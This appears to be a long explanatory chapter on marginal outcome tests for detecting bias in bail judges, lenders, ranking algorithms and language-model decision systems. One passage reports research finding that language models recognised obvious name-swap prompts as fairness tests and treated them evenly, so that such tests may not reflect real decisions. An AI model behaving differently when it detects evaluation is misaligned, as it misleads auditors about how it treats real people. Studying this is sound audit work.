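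If judges of the same court rank defendants of a given race in the same order and differ only in how many they release, the auditor can read the curve from their records. Suppose judges who release 71 of every 100 defendants see 0.2 more rearrests per 100 defendants than judges who release 70. The additional person released then has a 20 percent chance of rearrest. In general, the marginal treatment effect is the slope of the rearrest rate with respect to the release rate.

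Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, writes the test statistic as

β = E[Y* | U = 0, white] − E[Y* | U = 0, Black].

Y* is the difference between the outcome if the judge releases the person and the outcome if she does not. A detained defendant cannot commit a new crime outside jail, so in bail cases Y* is 1 for someone who would offend if released and 0 for anyone else. U is the judge's private ranking, set so that she releases everyone at or below zero and is indifferent at zero. The statistic therefore compares one point on the white curve with one point on the Black curve, each at the judge's release rate for that race. A positive β suggests that she held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

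### Bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) applied the design to 256,253 cases. They chose bail partly because judges have the narrow task of releasing most people while limiting misconduct before trial. Hearings last a few minutes, usually over a video link. In Philadelphia, seven specialist judges rotated through eight-hour shifts. In Miami, 170 trial judges took turns covering weekend bail hearings, typically once or twice a year. A defendant's judge therefore depended largely on the time of the arrest.

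The researchers compared judges within the same court and period, and measured each judge's leniency separately for white and Black defendants. The most lenient judge was 53.6 percentage points more likely to release a defendant than the strictest. Defendants' records and charges did not predict how lenient their assigned judge was, as one would expect if assignment was close to random.

| Effect of release on the chance of rearrest before the case ended | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap in points |
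|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison of averages, adjusted | 18.1% | 18.8% | −0.7 |
| Lenient against strict judges | 23.6% | 1.4% | 22.2 |
| Marginal treatment effects, equal weight per judge | 24.9% | 1.7% | 23.1 |

The first row comes from Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Online Appendix* (2020). Anyone relying on it would conclude that judges were slightly biased against white defendants. The gap at the margin is about thirty times as large and is in the opposite direction.

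The 22.2-point gap is also imprecise, with a standard error of 10.1 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 42. The result depends heavily on Miami, where the marginal-treatment-effect estimate is 24.9 points. In Philadelphia, which supplied most of the cases, it is 7.8 points with a standard error of 19.4. Philadelphia also has only seven judges, which is few for this design. Arnold and colleagues calculate that the spacing between judges in leniency could bias the lenient-against-strict estimate by up to 16.4 points there, compared with 1.6 in Miami.

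Arnold and colleagues think the judges relied on exaggerated stereotypes of Black defendants' risk rather than acting on dislike. They estimated similar gaps for white and Black judges and found none between Hispanic and other white defendants. The gap was 51 points among Miami judges with little bail experience and not statistically significant among experienced judges. They also showed that a modest exaggeration would explain the difference in release rates. If judges applied the white cutoff to everyone but believed the average Black defendant's risk of rearrest was 28.8 percent instead of 23.5 percent, they would release Black defendants at the observed rate.

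This evidence is suggestive at best. The estimates by judges' race have wide confidence intervals, and the difference between experienced and inexperienced judges is only marginally significant (p = 0.095). Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of misconduct. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### A judge who cares about more than misconduct

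*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that comparing the outcomes of marginal defendants across groups might not reveal bias, even if an auditor knew those outcomes with no sampling error and had no problems with random assignment.

In their model, a judge releases a defendant of race r with other characteristics v if

E[Y* | r, v] ≤ τ(r, v).

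The left side is the defendant's true average risk, and the right side is the risk the judge tolerates, which can depend on anything she sees. That tolerance combines the harm she thinks detention would do, any errors in her predictions, and any racial preference. Canay and colleagues compare people who differ only in race. Under their broader definition, a judge is unbiased if τ(white, v) = τ(Black, v) for every v, and biased against Black defendants if she tolerates less risk from them than from white defendants with the same v.

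A judge can pass under that definition and still fail the marginal outcome test. Suppose she doesn't want people to lose their jobs, so she tolerates a 30 percent risk from defendants who have jobs and a 20 percent risk from those who don't. She ignores race, and half the defendants of each race have jobs.

| Defendants | Risk she tolerates | Risk of white defendants | Risk of Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
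| With a job | 30% | 30% (marginal) | 10% (released) |
| Without a job | 20% | 40% (detained) | 20% (marginal) |

Her marginal white defendants have jobs and a 30 percent risk, while her marginal Black defendants have no jobs and a 20 percent risk. So β is 10 points, which looks like bias against Black defendants.

A small change produces the opposite error. If the judge now tolerates 5 points less risk from Black defendants in both rows, she is biased against them. But if her marginal Black defendants are now those with jobs, at 25 percent, and her marginal white defendants are those without, at 20 percent, β is −5 points and an auditor would report bias against white defendants. Canay and colleagues prove that β can be positive, negative or zero whether a judge is unbiased, biased against one race or biased against the other. The factor that causes the error need not be related to race;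 in the example, employment is equally common in both groups.

They also show that the test would work if the tolerated risk depended only on the judge and the defendant's race. A given judge would then tolerate a single level of risk for each race, and every marginal defendant of that race would have that risk. β would therefore equal the difference between the two levels. Economists call this restricted version an extended Roy model and the unrestricted one a generalized Roy model.

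The restriction is hard to meet in bail decisions. It rules out a judge whose concern for defendants' jobs or families varies between defendants of the same race, or whose prediction errors vary with demeanour or criminal record. Canay and colleagues find the restriction more plausible for loan officers who have a measured objective and good data on past borrowers, as in a study of a UK lender.

Arnold and colleagues looked for such considerations. The gap was 23.8 points after they reweighted the data so that Black and white defendants had the same recorded characteristics, and it was similar when they broadened the definition of misconduct to include missed court dates. These checks make it less likely that something like charge type explains the result, but they cannot rule out considerations that judges saw and the court files did not record.

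### Two definitions of bias

The 2018 paper defined a biased judge as one who sees more benefit in releasing white defendants than "observably identical" Black ones. Under that definition, the objection succeeds. In the *Online Appendix*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang acknowledged that their formal definition was not precise enough and replaced it. Under the new definition, a judge is biased if she sees more benefit in releasing her marginal white defendants than her marginal Black ones. In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, they argued that the critics had used an incomplete definition that they themselves had never held.

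The new definition makes the test valid, but almost automatically. A marginal defendant is someone whose risk equals the perceived benefit of release, so if marginal defendants of different races differ in risk, the perceived benefit of releasing them must differ too. Canay and colleagues object that the definition compares people who differ in more than race. Under it, the judge who protects jobs counts as biased even though her rule does not use race.

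Hull offers a better defence, because he starts from an independent idea of what unbiased decisions would look like. A judge has a mandate to limit some outcome. She practises accurate statistical discrimination if there is some set of information S for which

U = E[Y* | R, S] − t,

where R is race and t is one cutoff for everyone, so that her ranking follows a correct prediction of the mandated outcome. If no S makes this true, Hull says her decisions exhibit racial bias. For taste-based discrimination, he replaces t with a cutoff t(R) that differs by race.

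His first proposition is that a judge who practises taste-based discrimination always has a non-zero β. A marginal defendant has U = 0, so the judge's prediction for that defendant equals t(R). Her predictions are correct on average, so people for whom she predicts a risk of t(R) have an average risk of t(R). Therefore β = t(white) − t(Black), which is not zero.

The second proposition is that a non-zero β implies racial bias in Hull's sense. If the judge practised accurate statistical discrimination, the same argument would apply with a single cutoff t. Marginal defendants of both races would then have an average risk of t, so β = t − t = 0. A judge with a non-zero β therefore cannot be practising accurate statistical discrimination.

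Neither proof requires the auditor to know what the judge saw, which is the main advantage of Hull's definition. Under the other definition, the verdict can depend on which characteristics v includes, even when the decisions stay the same. Hull gives the example of a judge who overlooks part of what a defendant reveals at the hearing but predicts correctly from the rest and applies one cutoff. If v includes what she missed, the risk she tolerates appears to vary from person to person, and the model of Canay and colleagues no longer supports the test. Under Hull's definition, she has a β of zero and no racial bias, which seems right.

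The two sides still disagree about the judge who protects jobs. She has departed from her mandate, so she is biased under Hull's definition, but she treats race as irrelevant, so she is not biased under Canay and colleagues' definition. A non-zero β rules out the defence that the judge was only predicting misconduct accurately and holding everyone to one standard. To conclude that race itself changed the standard, an auditor also has to assume that nothing else did.

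Hull's conclusion also depends on measuring the right outcome. Canay and colleagues note that most US jurisdictions tell bail judges to consider how serious any misconduct might be as well as how likely it is. If the measured outcome is rearrest of any kind, a judge could have a non-zero β because she follows that instruction.

### Tastes, mistakes and the slope of the curve

Two judges can make the same decisions for different reasons, like the prejudiced and mistaken lenders who both held group B to 0.90, and β cannot distinguish between such judges. In Hull's example, a judge combines a group average with a noisy impression of the individual. Suppose the outcome is a harm score that averages 20 in both groups, and an accurate prediction weights the average and the impression equally.

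- A prejudiced judge predicts accurately but releases white defendants up to a predicted score of 25 and Black defendants only up to 20. In terms of her impression of the individual, the limits are 30 and 20.
- A mistaken judge uses a cutoff of 25 for everyone but believes that the Black average is 30. For a Black defendant who gives an impression of 20, she predicts 25 and just grants release. Her limits are also 30 and 20.

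Both judges release the same people and have a β of 5 points.

The rest of the marginal treatment effect curve is also somewhat informative. A judge who ranks people by accurate predictions releases the safest first, so each additional person should be riskier than the last and the curve should rise. Hull's third proposition is that the converse also holds. If the curves for both races rise throughout, there is some set of information that would make the judge's decisions look like accurate prediction, with cutoffs that may differ by race. The proof uses the judge's own ranking as that information, because if true risk rises steadily along the ranking, following it is the same as following an accurate prediction of risk.

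| Shape of the two curves | β = 0 | β ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise throughout | Accurate statistical discrimination | Taste-based discrimination |
| At least one does not | Biased beliefs | Biased beliefs |

"Biased beliefs" is a residual category, and it includes judges who correctly predict something other than the mandated outcome. Hull stresses that all these labels describe how a judge's decisions look, and that her actual motives may differ. The mistaken judge above has rising curves, so she would be classified as taste-based.

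The judge who protects jobs would too. Within each race, the defendants she is less willing to release are riskier, so both curves rise. Her decisions match those of a judge who cares only about misconduct and tolerates 30 percent risk from white defendants and 20 percent from Black defendants. Hull argues that when the curves rise, researchers can adopt the extended Roy model without loss, because it fits the decisions. Canay and colleagues reply that two models with different meanings can fit the same data, and that the fit does not make either one true. Canay and colleagues are right on the narrow question of whether race entered the judge's rule.

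A falling curve is more informative because accurate prediction could not produce it with any pair of cutoffs. The Miami and Philadelphia results suggest such a curve. Released Black defendants had an adjusted rearrest rate of about 19 percent, but the rate for those at the margin was close to zero. If judges had released Black defendants in order of true risk, the marginal ones would have been the riskiest of those released. Arnold and colleagues infer that judges made substantial errors, with every judge releasing some fairly risky Black defendants while judges disagreed about safer ones. That fits their stereotype explanation better than simple prejudice. However, Hull reports that a later bail study, which allowed judges to differ in skill, found rising curves.

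Differences in judges' skill are a serious problem for the whole design. If one judge assesses defendants' risk more accurately than another, the two rank defendants differently, and the more lenient judge may detain someone the stricter one would release. Canay and colleagues show that the estimated slope can then give some marginal defendants negative weight. In principle, the slope could be negative even if release raised the risk of misconduct for every marginal defendant.

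In Hull's preferred experiment, researchers would persuade one judge to release slightly more people in a randomly chosen set of cases, then observe what the additional defendants of each race do. This avoids comparing different judges. A study of Texas state troopers came close to this design by using changes in how often the same trooper searched drivers of a given race. Its estimates were similar to those from comparing different troopers, which supports the usual method in that setting.

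The Texas study found no gap at the margin, even though troopers treated minority drivers differently. Once the researchers accounted for recorded characteristics, the typical trooper seemed to search almost at random within each race, but searched minority drivers more. Random searches give a flat curve, so searching more people does not change the success rate at the margin, and β can be zero however unequal the search rates are. Accurate statistical discrimination also gives a β of zero, but it can give equally safe people of different races different chances of release. Capturing that difference requires a broader measure of unequal treatment. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how random assignment of judges can also help estimate this measure.

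## Testing an algorithm at its cutoff

When software makes the decision, an auditor with access to its records can find the marginal cases directly, because they are the applicants who scored just above the cutoff. The lender approved them, so their outcomes are on record. The auditor doesn't need a second, more lenient decision-maker, random assignment, or the assumption that two people rank applicants in the same order.

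The score takes the place of the judge's private ranking, which no court file contained. For a lender with score s and a single cutoff t, the marginal outcome test compares

Pr(Y = 1 | s = t, group A) with Pr(Y = 1 | s = t, group B).

As Hull points out, this is also a test of calibration, the agreement between predicted and realised outcome rates. If the score is calibrated within each group, 85 percent of borrowers with a score of 0.85 repay in both group A and group B. If borrowers with the same score repay at different rates in the two groups, the score is wrong for at least one group. The marginal outcome test can detect such a difference only at the cutoff. It cannot detect errors that affect both groups equally, such as a score of 0.85 when both groups repay at 80 percent, which cost the lender money but favour neither group.

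### The procedure

*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) sets out the procedure for LinkedIn, the professional networking site where both authors then worked. For a lender, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the score, group and outcome of every approved case. The outcome should be the one the score is meant to predict, because groups could differ on any other outcome simply because nobody built the model to predict it.
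2. Choose a narrow band of scores that starts at the cutoff, such as 0.85 to 0.87. The band cannot extend below the cutoff, where there are no outcomes.
3. Within the band, fit the regression Y = a + b·B + c·s + error, where Y is 1 for a repaid loan and B is 1 for a member of group B.
4. Look at the sign of b. If it is positive, borrowers from group B repay more often than borrowers from group A with the same score. The score underestimates group B, and the lender is in effect holding it to a higher standard. If b is negative, the higher standard applies to group A. The signs mean the reverse if the outcome is a bad one, such as default, or if the decision is a burden, such as a search.

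The regression includes the score because scores vary even within a narrow band. Suppose the band runs from 0.85 to 0.89 and the score is accurate for everyone, but group A's borrowers average 0.88 and group B's average 0.86. Comparing the two groups' repayment rates would show a gap of 2 percentage points, which is the inframarginality problem on a small scale. The term c·s removes this gap. A narrower band also reduces the problem, but it contains fewer cases, which makes the estimate noisier. Yu and Saint-Jacques used the tenth of approved cases closest to the cutoff.

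As a check on the model, the score band just above the cutoff should have the worst outcomes of any approved band. If it doesn't, outcomes do not consistently improve with the score, which is a more basic problem than unfairness.

If staff can override the software, the band contains only the people staff approved, and the result reflects staff judgement as well as the score. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with proper record-keeping, an auditor can at least see where people overrode the algorithm.

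### The running example with an inaccurate score

The running example has so far assumed that the score equals the true repayment probability. Now suppose that at a score of 0.85, where the lender has 200 borrowers from group A and 400 from group B, 88 percent of group A's borrowers repay but only 82 percent of group B's do. Expected profit is 100p − 85, so a marginal loan earns 3 in group A and loses 3 in group B. The coefficient b is −0.06, so the score favours group B.

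The lender uses the same cutoff for both groups, but its marginal borrowers repay at 88 percent in group A and 82 percent in group B. It earns 600 on the marginal loans to group A and loses 1,200 on those to group B. If the score is off by the same amount just below the cutoff, the lender also refuses people in group A with a score of 0.83 who would have been profitable, though it has no repayment records to confirm this.

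The simpler tests do worse here. If the score is still accurate at 0.95, the overall repayment rates are 93.3 percent for group A and 86.3 percent for group B. The plain outcome test indicates discrimination against group A. This is now correct, but the test gave the same result when the score was accurate and both groups faced the same standard. The robust test is inconclusive because group B has both the lower approval rate and the lower repayment rate.

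### LinkedIn's job notifications

Yu and Saint-Jacques applied the procedure to an old version of InstaJob, a LinkedIn system that notifies members about new job postings. Its score predicts an outcome that is 0 if the member does not apply, an undisclosed value between 0 and 1 if the member applies but the recruiter pays no attention to the application, and 1 if the recruiter does pay attention to it. InstaJob notifies every member whose score for a job is above a common threshold.

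Men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, both just above the threshold and at higher scores. The system therefore underpredicted men's outcomes, so a man had to be a better match than a woman to get the same notification.

To measure how many outcomes the algorithm lost, the researchers simulated a corrected system. They replaced each score with a prediction from the band regressions, which included gender. They then gave the same number of notifications for each job to the candidates with the highest predictions. Men and members of unknown gender received more notifications, women received fewer, and total outcomes rose by almost 1 percent. This gain corresponds to the profit that Becker's prejudiced lender gives up. It is small because the correction only swaps candidates near the threshold, who are the least likely to apply or to interest a recruiter.

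The 1 percent is a prediction that assumes the pattern just above the threshold continues below it, because some of the people who gained a notification in the simulation had never received one in reality.

### Why a ranking needs a test at every score

Many systems rank candidates instead of approving or refusing them. LinkedIn's People You May Know, for example, shows each member a ranked list of possible contacts. Members can stop scrolling at any point, so candidates placed higher are more likely to be seen. A small change in anyone's score can move that person up or down the list, so there is a margin at every score.

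Suppose a score is accurate at 0.85 but underestimates group B's best candidates, giving 0.92 to people whose true value is 0.95. A lender with a cutoff of 0.85 approves them all, so the error does no harm. In a ranking, the same error puts them below weaker candidates from group A. An auditor of a ranking therefore has to divide the whole range of scores into bands and run the regression in each. The ranking passes only if the groups have equal outcomes at every score they share.

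In People You May Know, women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the system scored women too low. The same method gave the opposite result for job notifications on the same platform. The paper also describes a simulated correction in which men moved up the rankings. This contradicts the finding that women were scored too low, but the comparison at similar scores is more direct evidence than the simulation.

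This method requires a score that means the same thing in every list, but some ranking systems produce scores that only order the candidates within one search. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) therefore compares neighbours in the list. A ranker that sorts people by expected outcome should put the better prospect first, regardless of group. If women ranked directly above men do worse on average than those men, swapping each such pair would improve the results, so the ranking is biased against men.

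One complication for this test is that a higher place in the list can itself improve the outcome. Suppose the upper candidate gets a click 11 percent of the time and the lower one 10 percent, but moving up one place raises anyone's clicks by a fifth. The lower candidate would have got 12 percent in the upper place, so the order was wrong even though the raw figures looked right. An auditor can correct for this if an experiment with randomly ordered lists has measured the effect of position.

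The test can also miss a small bias. If neighbouring cases usually differ by 2 points in expected outcome, a penalty of 1 point against one group may not reverse any of the averages. The problem shrinks in longer lists, where neighbours are more alike.

Roth and colleagues checked their method on InstaJob, where they could compare its results with the scores. They ranked the top 11 notified candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. When a woman was ranked directly above a man, the man did better on average at all ten positions, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. When a man was ranked above a woman, the man also did better, as expected from his higher rank. The scores led to the same conclusion, which is good evidence that an outsider who sees only ranks, groups and outcomes can detect a bias of this size.

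### What failure means for a system without tastes

A lender's software does not dislike anyone, so a gap at the cutoff needs another explanation.

*The score may predict badly for one group.* Yu and Saint-Jacques mention two possible causes. The training data may come mostly from one group, so that the model applies that group's patterns to everyone, or the data may not represent the people the system will score. The labels can also be wrong. Roth and colleagues show that if the training data understate one group's outcomes by a fixed amount, an algorithm trained on them behaves like a prejudiced decision-maker who deducts that amount from every member of the group.

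*The company may have chosen the wrong target.* The model might accurately predict something other than what the decision is supposed to achieve. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts arrests, when arrests can overstate how often black defendants offend. If the auditor also uses arrests as the outcome, the procedure above will not detect this problem, because the score predicts arrests correctly. The auditor would need a better measure of offending to detect it.

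Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this limit deliberately. They want to separate the algorithm's errors from its users' prejudices, since the two need different remedies. If recruiters ignore women's applications, better scores will not change their behavior. Separating the two helps an engineer find the fault, but a platform would pass the test even if it sent women fewer notifications because it accurately predicted how prejudiced recruiters would respond.

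*The company may have set different cutoffs for different groups.* An auditor can find this in the system's settings. To test for it with outcomes, the auditor should compare borrowers just above each group's own cutoff, without controlling for the score. If the score is accurate and the cutoff is 0.85 for group A and 0.90 for group B, these marginal borrowers repay at 85 and 90 percent, which reveals the double standard. Borrowers with equal scores would repay at the same rate in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

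A lender that uses a separate cutoff for each group can also pass the marginal outcome test with a miscalibrated score. If the score understates the probability of repayment by 3 percentage points for group A and overstates it by 3 points for group B, the lender could set cutoffs of 0.82 for A and 0.88 for B. Then 85 percent of marginal borrowers in each group would repay. The test is therefore equivalent to calibration at the cutoff only when everyone faces the same cutoff.

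Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms make it easier to separate such causes, provided the company has kept the training data, the list of inputs and the objective. Outcomes alone could not show whether the judge who protected jobs also considered race. An auditor examining an algorithm can look up its inputs and cutoffs, then retrain the model with a different target or different data to see whether the gap closes.

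A lender can also pass the test while discriminating, and Corbett-Davies and Goel give redlining as an example. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood. Residents of the north repay at 89 percent and residents of the south at 83 percent, with no difference between groups within either area. The score is calibrated for both groups, and a cutoff of 85 percent excludes everyone in the south. If most minority applicants live there, the bank refuses many who are creditworthy, yet its marginal borrowers in the north repay at the same rate in both groups. Calibration limits how wrong a score can be about a group on average, but a lender can meet it without finding out which members of the group are good risks.

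### Why a blind model can fail without any error in training

A blind model excludes protected characteristics such as race and gender. For applicants with inputs x, the most accurate score it can give is an average over the groups:

s(x) = Pr(A | x) · Pr(Y = 1 | x, A) + Pr(B | x) · Pr(Y = 1 | x, B).

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 borrowers with identical inputs, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and that 88 percent of group A and 82 percent of group B repaid. The best group-blind prediction of repayment is 0.85 for every borrower. That score is right for the 1,000 borrowers as a whole, but 3 points too low for group A and 3 points too high for group B. The data and the fitting contain no mistakes, and more data would not change the prediction.

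The average also depends on the mix of groups. In the running example, the band at 0.85 contains twice as many borrowers from group B as from group A, and the two groups together repay at 84 percent. A blind model trained on an equal mix would therefore be slightly wrong overall as well.

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. The score did not account for gender, and women reoffend less than men with similar criminal records, so a judge who detained everyone above a given score would have held women to a stricter standard.

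A model that ignores race and gender can also favour a group usually expected to be at a disadvantage. Coots and colleagues did not have the lender's internal score, so they built their own race- and gender-blind model. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it clearly underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. At a common cutoff, such errors would favour Black applicants and work slightly against women. One explanation the researchers offer is that the inputs a lender may legally use do not capture everything that affects default.

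According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), adding group membership as an input typically corrects the error. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. The paper also warns that the public may not accept models that use group membership, even where they are legal. Leaving group membership out does no harm if it adds nothing to the prediction beyond the other inputs.

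Corbett-Davies and Goel regard using a gender-blind score in Broward County as discrimination against women. Hull's definition of bias leads to a similar conclusion, because it compares decisions with an accurate prediction that takes group membership into account. Many people would find it odd to call a lender biased for ignoring race. A gap at the cutoff shows that the lender is accepting different levels of risk from the two groups, but if the model is blind, the gap is no evidence that anyone intended this or made a technical mistake.

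### Language models and input-swap tests

A system built on a language model may answer only "approve" or "deny" without a score, so an auditor has no band of approvals just above the cutoff to examine. Sometimes the auditor can recover a score. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number for each possible next word. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, subtract the number for denial from the number for approval. The difference is positive for approvals and close to zero for marginal cases. An auditor with repayment records could use the approvals just above zero as the band, because the procedure needs only a ranking and a cutoff, not a repayment probability. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents its model from someone else may not have.

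Any auditor who can query the system can run an input-swap test instead. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a signal of group membership such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody can meaningfully ask a human decision-maker how the decision would have changed if one feature of the applicant had been different.

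An input-swap test checks whether changing only the group signal changes the decision, which outcomes cannot establish. It needs no repayment records, so it works for denied applicants and for systems that have not yet made a loan. But it cannot show whether the score is accurate for either group. Input-swap and outcome tests can therefore give different results for the same lender, as the running example shows for two people with identical inputs.

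| Model | Scores for A and B | Repayment at a score of 0.85, A and B | Input-swap test | Test at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.85 and 0.85 | 88% and 82% | No gap | Gap of 6 points |
| Aware and accurate | 0.88 and 0.82 | 85% and 85% | Gap of 6 points | No gap |

The blind model gives identical applications the same decision, but it accepts more risk from group B. To hold both groups to the same standard of risk, the aware model has to treat identical applications differently depending on the applicant's group.

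Bowen, Stein and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised 2025). They varied the applicant's race and credit score in 1,000 real US mortgage applications. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. When only a name signalled race, the gap was 1.3 points. Instructing the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap when race was stated outright.

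The swap test alone doesn't show whether the model was using race to make accurate predictions. Bowen and colleagues therefore examined another 1,000 loans with repayment records. Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, but when the prompt included the borrower's actual race, the model recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers, even after adjustment for credit quality. Accurate prediction therefore explains the gap poorly, although the evidence covers only approved loans.

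The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, and results have changed since. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Because results differ between models, a company that replaces its model needs to test the new one.

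Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Appearing first in a list helped a candidate about as much as the largest group effect they measured in rankings. However, the lending and triage rankings were not precise enough to rule out a gap as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

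Vohra and Ravikiran also found that a model's output can depend on how obvious the test is. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a fairness test. Equal rankings in such a test reveal little about decisions on real applications, which are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality, and the models then volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2 percent of the time.

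*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of the measured bias depended on which cue signaled a person's group. Different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. The paper also cites evidence that models can infer a person's group from the prose of a résumé without a name, and that dialect alone can change their decisions. A test that swaps names could miss both effects.

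Tripathy and Buckmann found equal approval rates for matched mortgage applications with Black- and white-sounding names, but the model's internal calculations still strongly reflected the difference in names. Unlike a credit score with no race input, the model still had information about race, and its equal treatment was a learned behaviour. A lender that changes the prompt or retrains the model therefore cannot assume that approval rates will stay equal.

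## Which outcome to compare: repayment, short-run return or long-run profit

An auditor running an outcome test must choose which outcome to use. The choice didn't matter in the running example because every borrower takes one loan at one price, so a group that repays more often is always more profitable. Real customers may miss payments and catch up, or come back for more loans, so someone with a bad first few months can still be worth lending to. Becker's argument is about profit, but auditors often use default because they can seldom observe profit. A study of a British lender found that the two outcomes can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions.

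### A high-cost lender in the UK

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a company that makes small loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663 percent. After a month, customers in good standing could top the loan back up to its original amount. The company made most of its profit from these top-ups over the next one to two years. Repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

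Loan examiners in the company's branches decided whether to approve first-time applicants. A blind rotation system assigned applicants to examiners, so the researchers could compare lenient and strict examiners in the same way as lenient and strict judges. Native-born applicants could get any examiner working that day, while immigrants got one from their own ethnic background. The data cover 45,507 applications and 254 examiners from 2012 to 2014.

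The researchers measured long-run profit as everything a customer paid the company minus everything the company paid the customer, over the first loan and all later ones. They then estimated this profit and the default rate on the first loan for marginal applicants.

| Groups compared | Long-run profit per marginal borrower | Gap in profit | Gap in first-loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant and native-born | £767 and £197 | £570 | −2.5 points |
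| Older and younger | £688 and £340 | £348 | −14.4 points |
| Women and men | £161 and £171 | −£10 | −8.3 points |

Marginal immigrant borrowers were almost four times as profitable as marginal native-born borrowers, and older borrowers were twice as profitable as younger ones. By Becker's reasoning, the examiners held immigrants and older applicants to a stricter standard. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the profit gaps are roughly £230 to £910 for immigrants and £30 to £670 for older applicants, but both exclude zero. The researchers found no bias for or against women. Comparing average instead of marginal borrowers would have reduced the gaps to £102 for immigrants and £88 for older applicants, and also suggested bias against women.

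None of the gaps in default is statistically significant, so an auditor with only the default records would have had no grounds for a finding against this lender.

### Why examiners refused profitable customers

The examiners' pay may explain this. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. They earned nothing for long-run profit. The working-paper version, *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2018), explains that the company thought it infeasible to wait one or two years to assess an examiner. Staff turnover was 62 percent over six months.

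Dobbie and colleagues model this as follows. Suppose the short-run result that determines the bonus is on average β times the customer's long-run profit, where β can differ between groups. An examiner approves an applicant if

b × β × (expected long-run profit) ≥ t,

where b is the strength of the bonus and t is the examiner's cost of approving a loan. The examiner's cutoff for long-run profit is therefore t/(bβ). A weak bonus raises this cutoff for everyone, which is inefficient but treats the groups alike. A lower β for one group raises the cutoff for that group only. If t/b is £100 and β is 1 for native-born applicants and 0.5 for immigrants, native-born applicants need an expected profit of £100 and immigrants need £200. The examiner in this model has no dislike of immigrants and no mistaken beliefs about them.

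Immigrant and older applicants may have a lower β because they have less cash to fall back on. A lost shift or an unexpected bill would then make them miss an early payment, even if they would have been good customers for years. The researchers did not have the income and spending data to test this.

They tested whether examiners were in effect minimizing early default. They found no significant gaps in default, but this is only weak evidence that examiners were doing so. For older applicants, the confidence interval runs from 35 points lower to 6 points higher, so examiners could have been biased on this measure too.

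The way examiners ranked applicants is better evidence. The researchers sorted examiners into fifths by leniency. The share of applicants who got loans was 8.5 percentage points lower in the second most lenient fifth than in the most lenient, and the default rate was 2.3 points lower. The examiners therefore had some skill at spotting early defaulters, though an algorithm that predicted default could have cut the rate by 4.8 points with the same number of extra refusals. But the examiners' extra refusals also lowered long-run profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than refusing people at random. Examiners who cared about long-run profit would be unlikely to choose this way.

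Immigrants usually faced an examiner of their own background, and the examiners tended to be older themselves, so prejudice explains the results less well, though these facts don't rule it out.

### A model trained on early default

A lender that replaces its examiners with software can build the same problem into the model. Early default is a tempting training label because lenders can observe it within months, whereas lifetime profit takes years to measure. A model trained on early default will optimize for the examiners' goal more consistently than they did.

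In the running example, suppose borrowers from group B who repay tend to come back, and their later loans earn the lender an average of 20 more per person. Borrowers from group A never return. The lifetime profit from an applicant in B is then 35p − 85(1 − p), or 120p − 85. The lender's score predicts repayment of the first loan perfectly, and its cutoff is 0.85 for everyone.

| Outcome among borrowers at the cutoff | Group A | Group B | Result of the test |
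|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of the first loan | 85% | 85% | No gap |
| Profit on the first loan | 0 | 0 | No gap |
| Lifetime profit | 0 | 17 | Against B |

The lender also refuses 400 applicants from B who have a repayment probability of 0.75 and would bring in an average lifetime profit of 5. It forgoes 2,000 in profit, and an auditor who tests only the outcome the model predicts will find nothing wrong.

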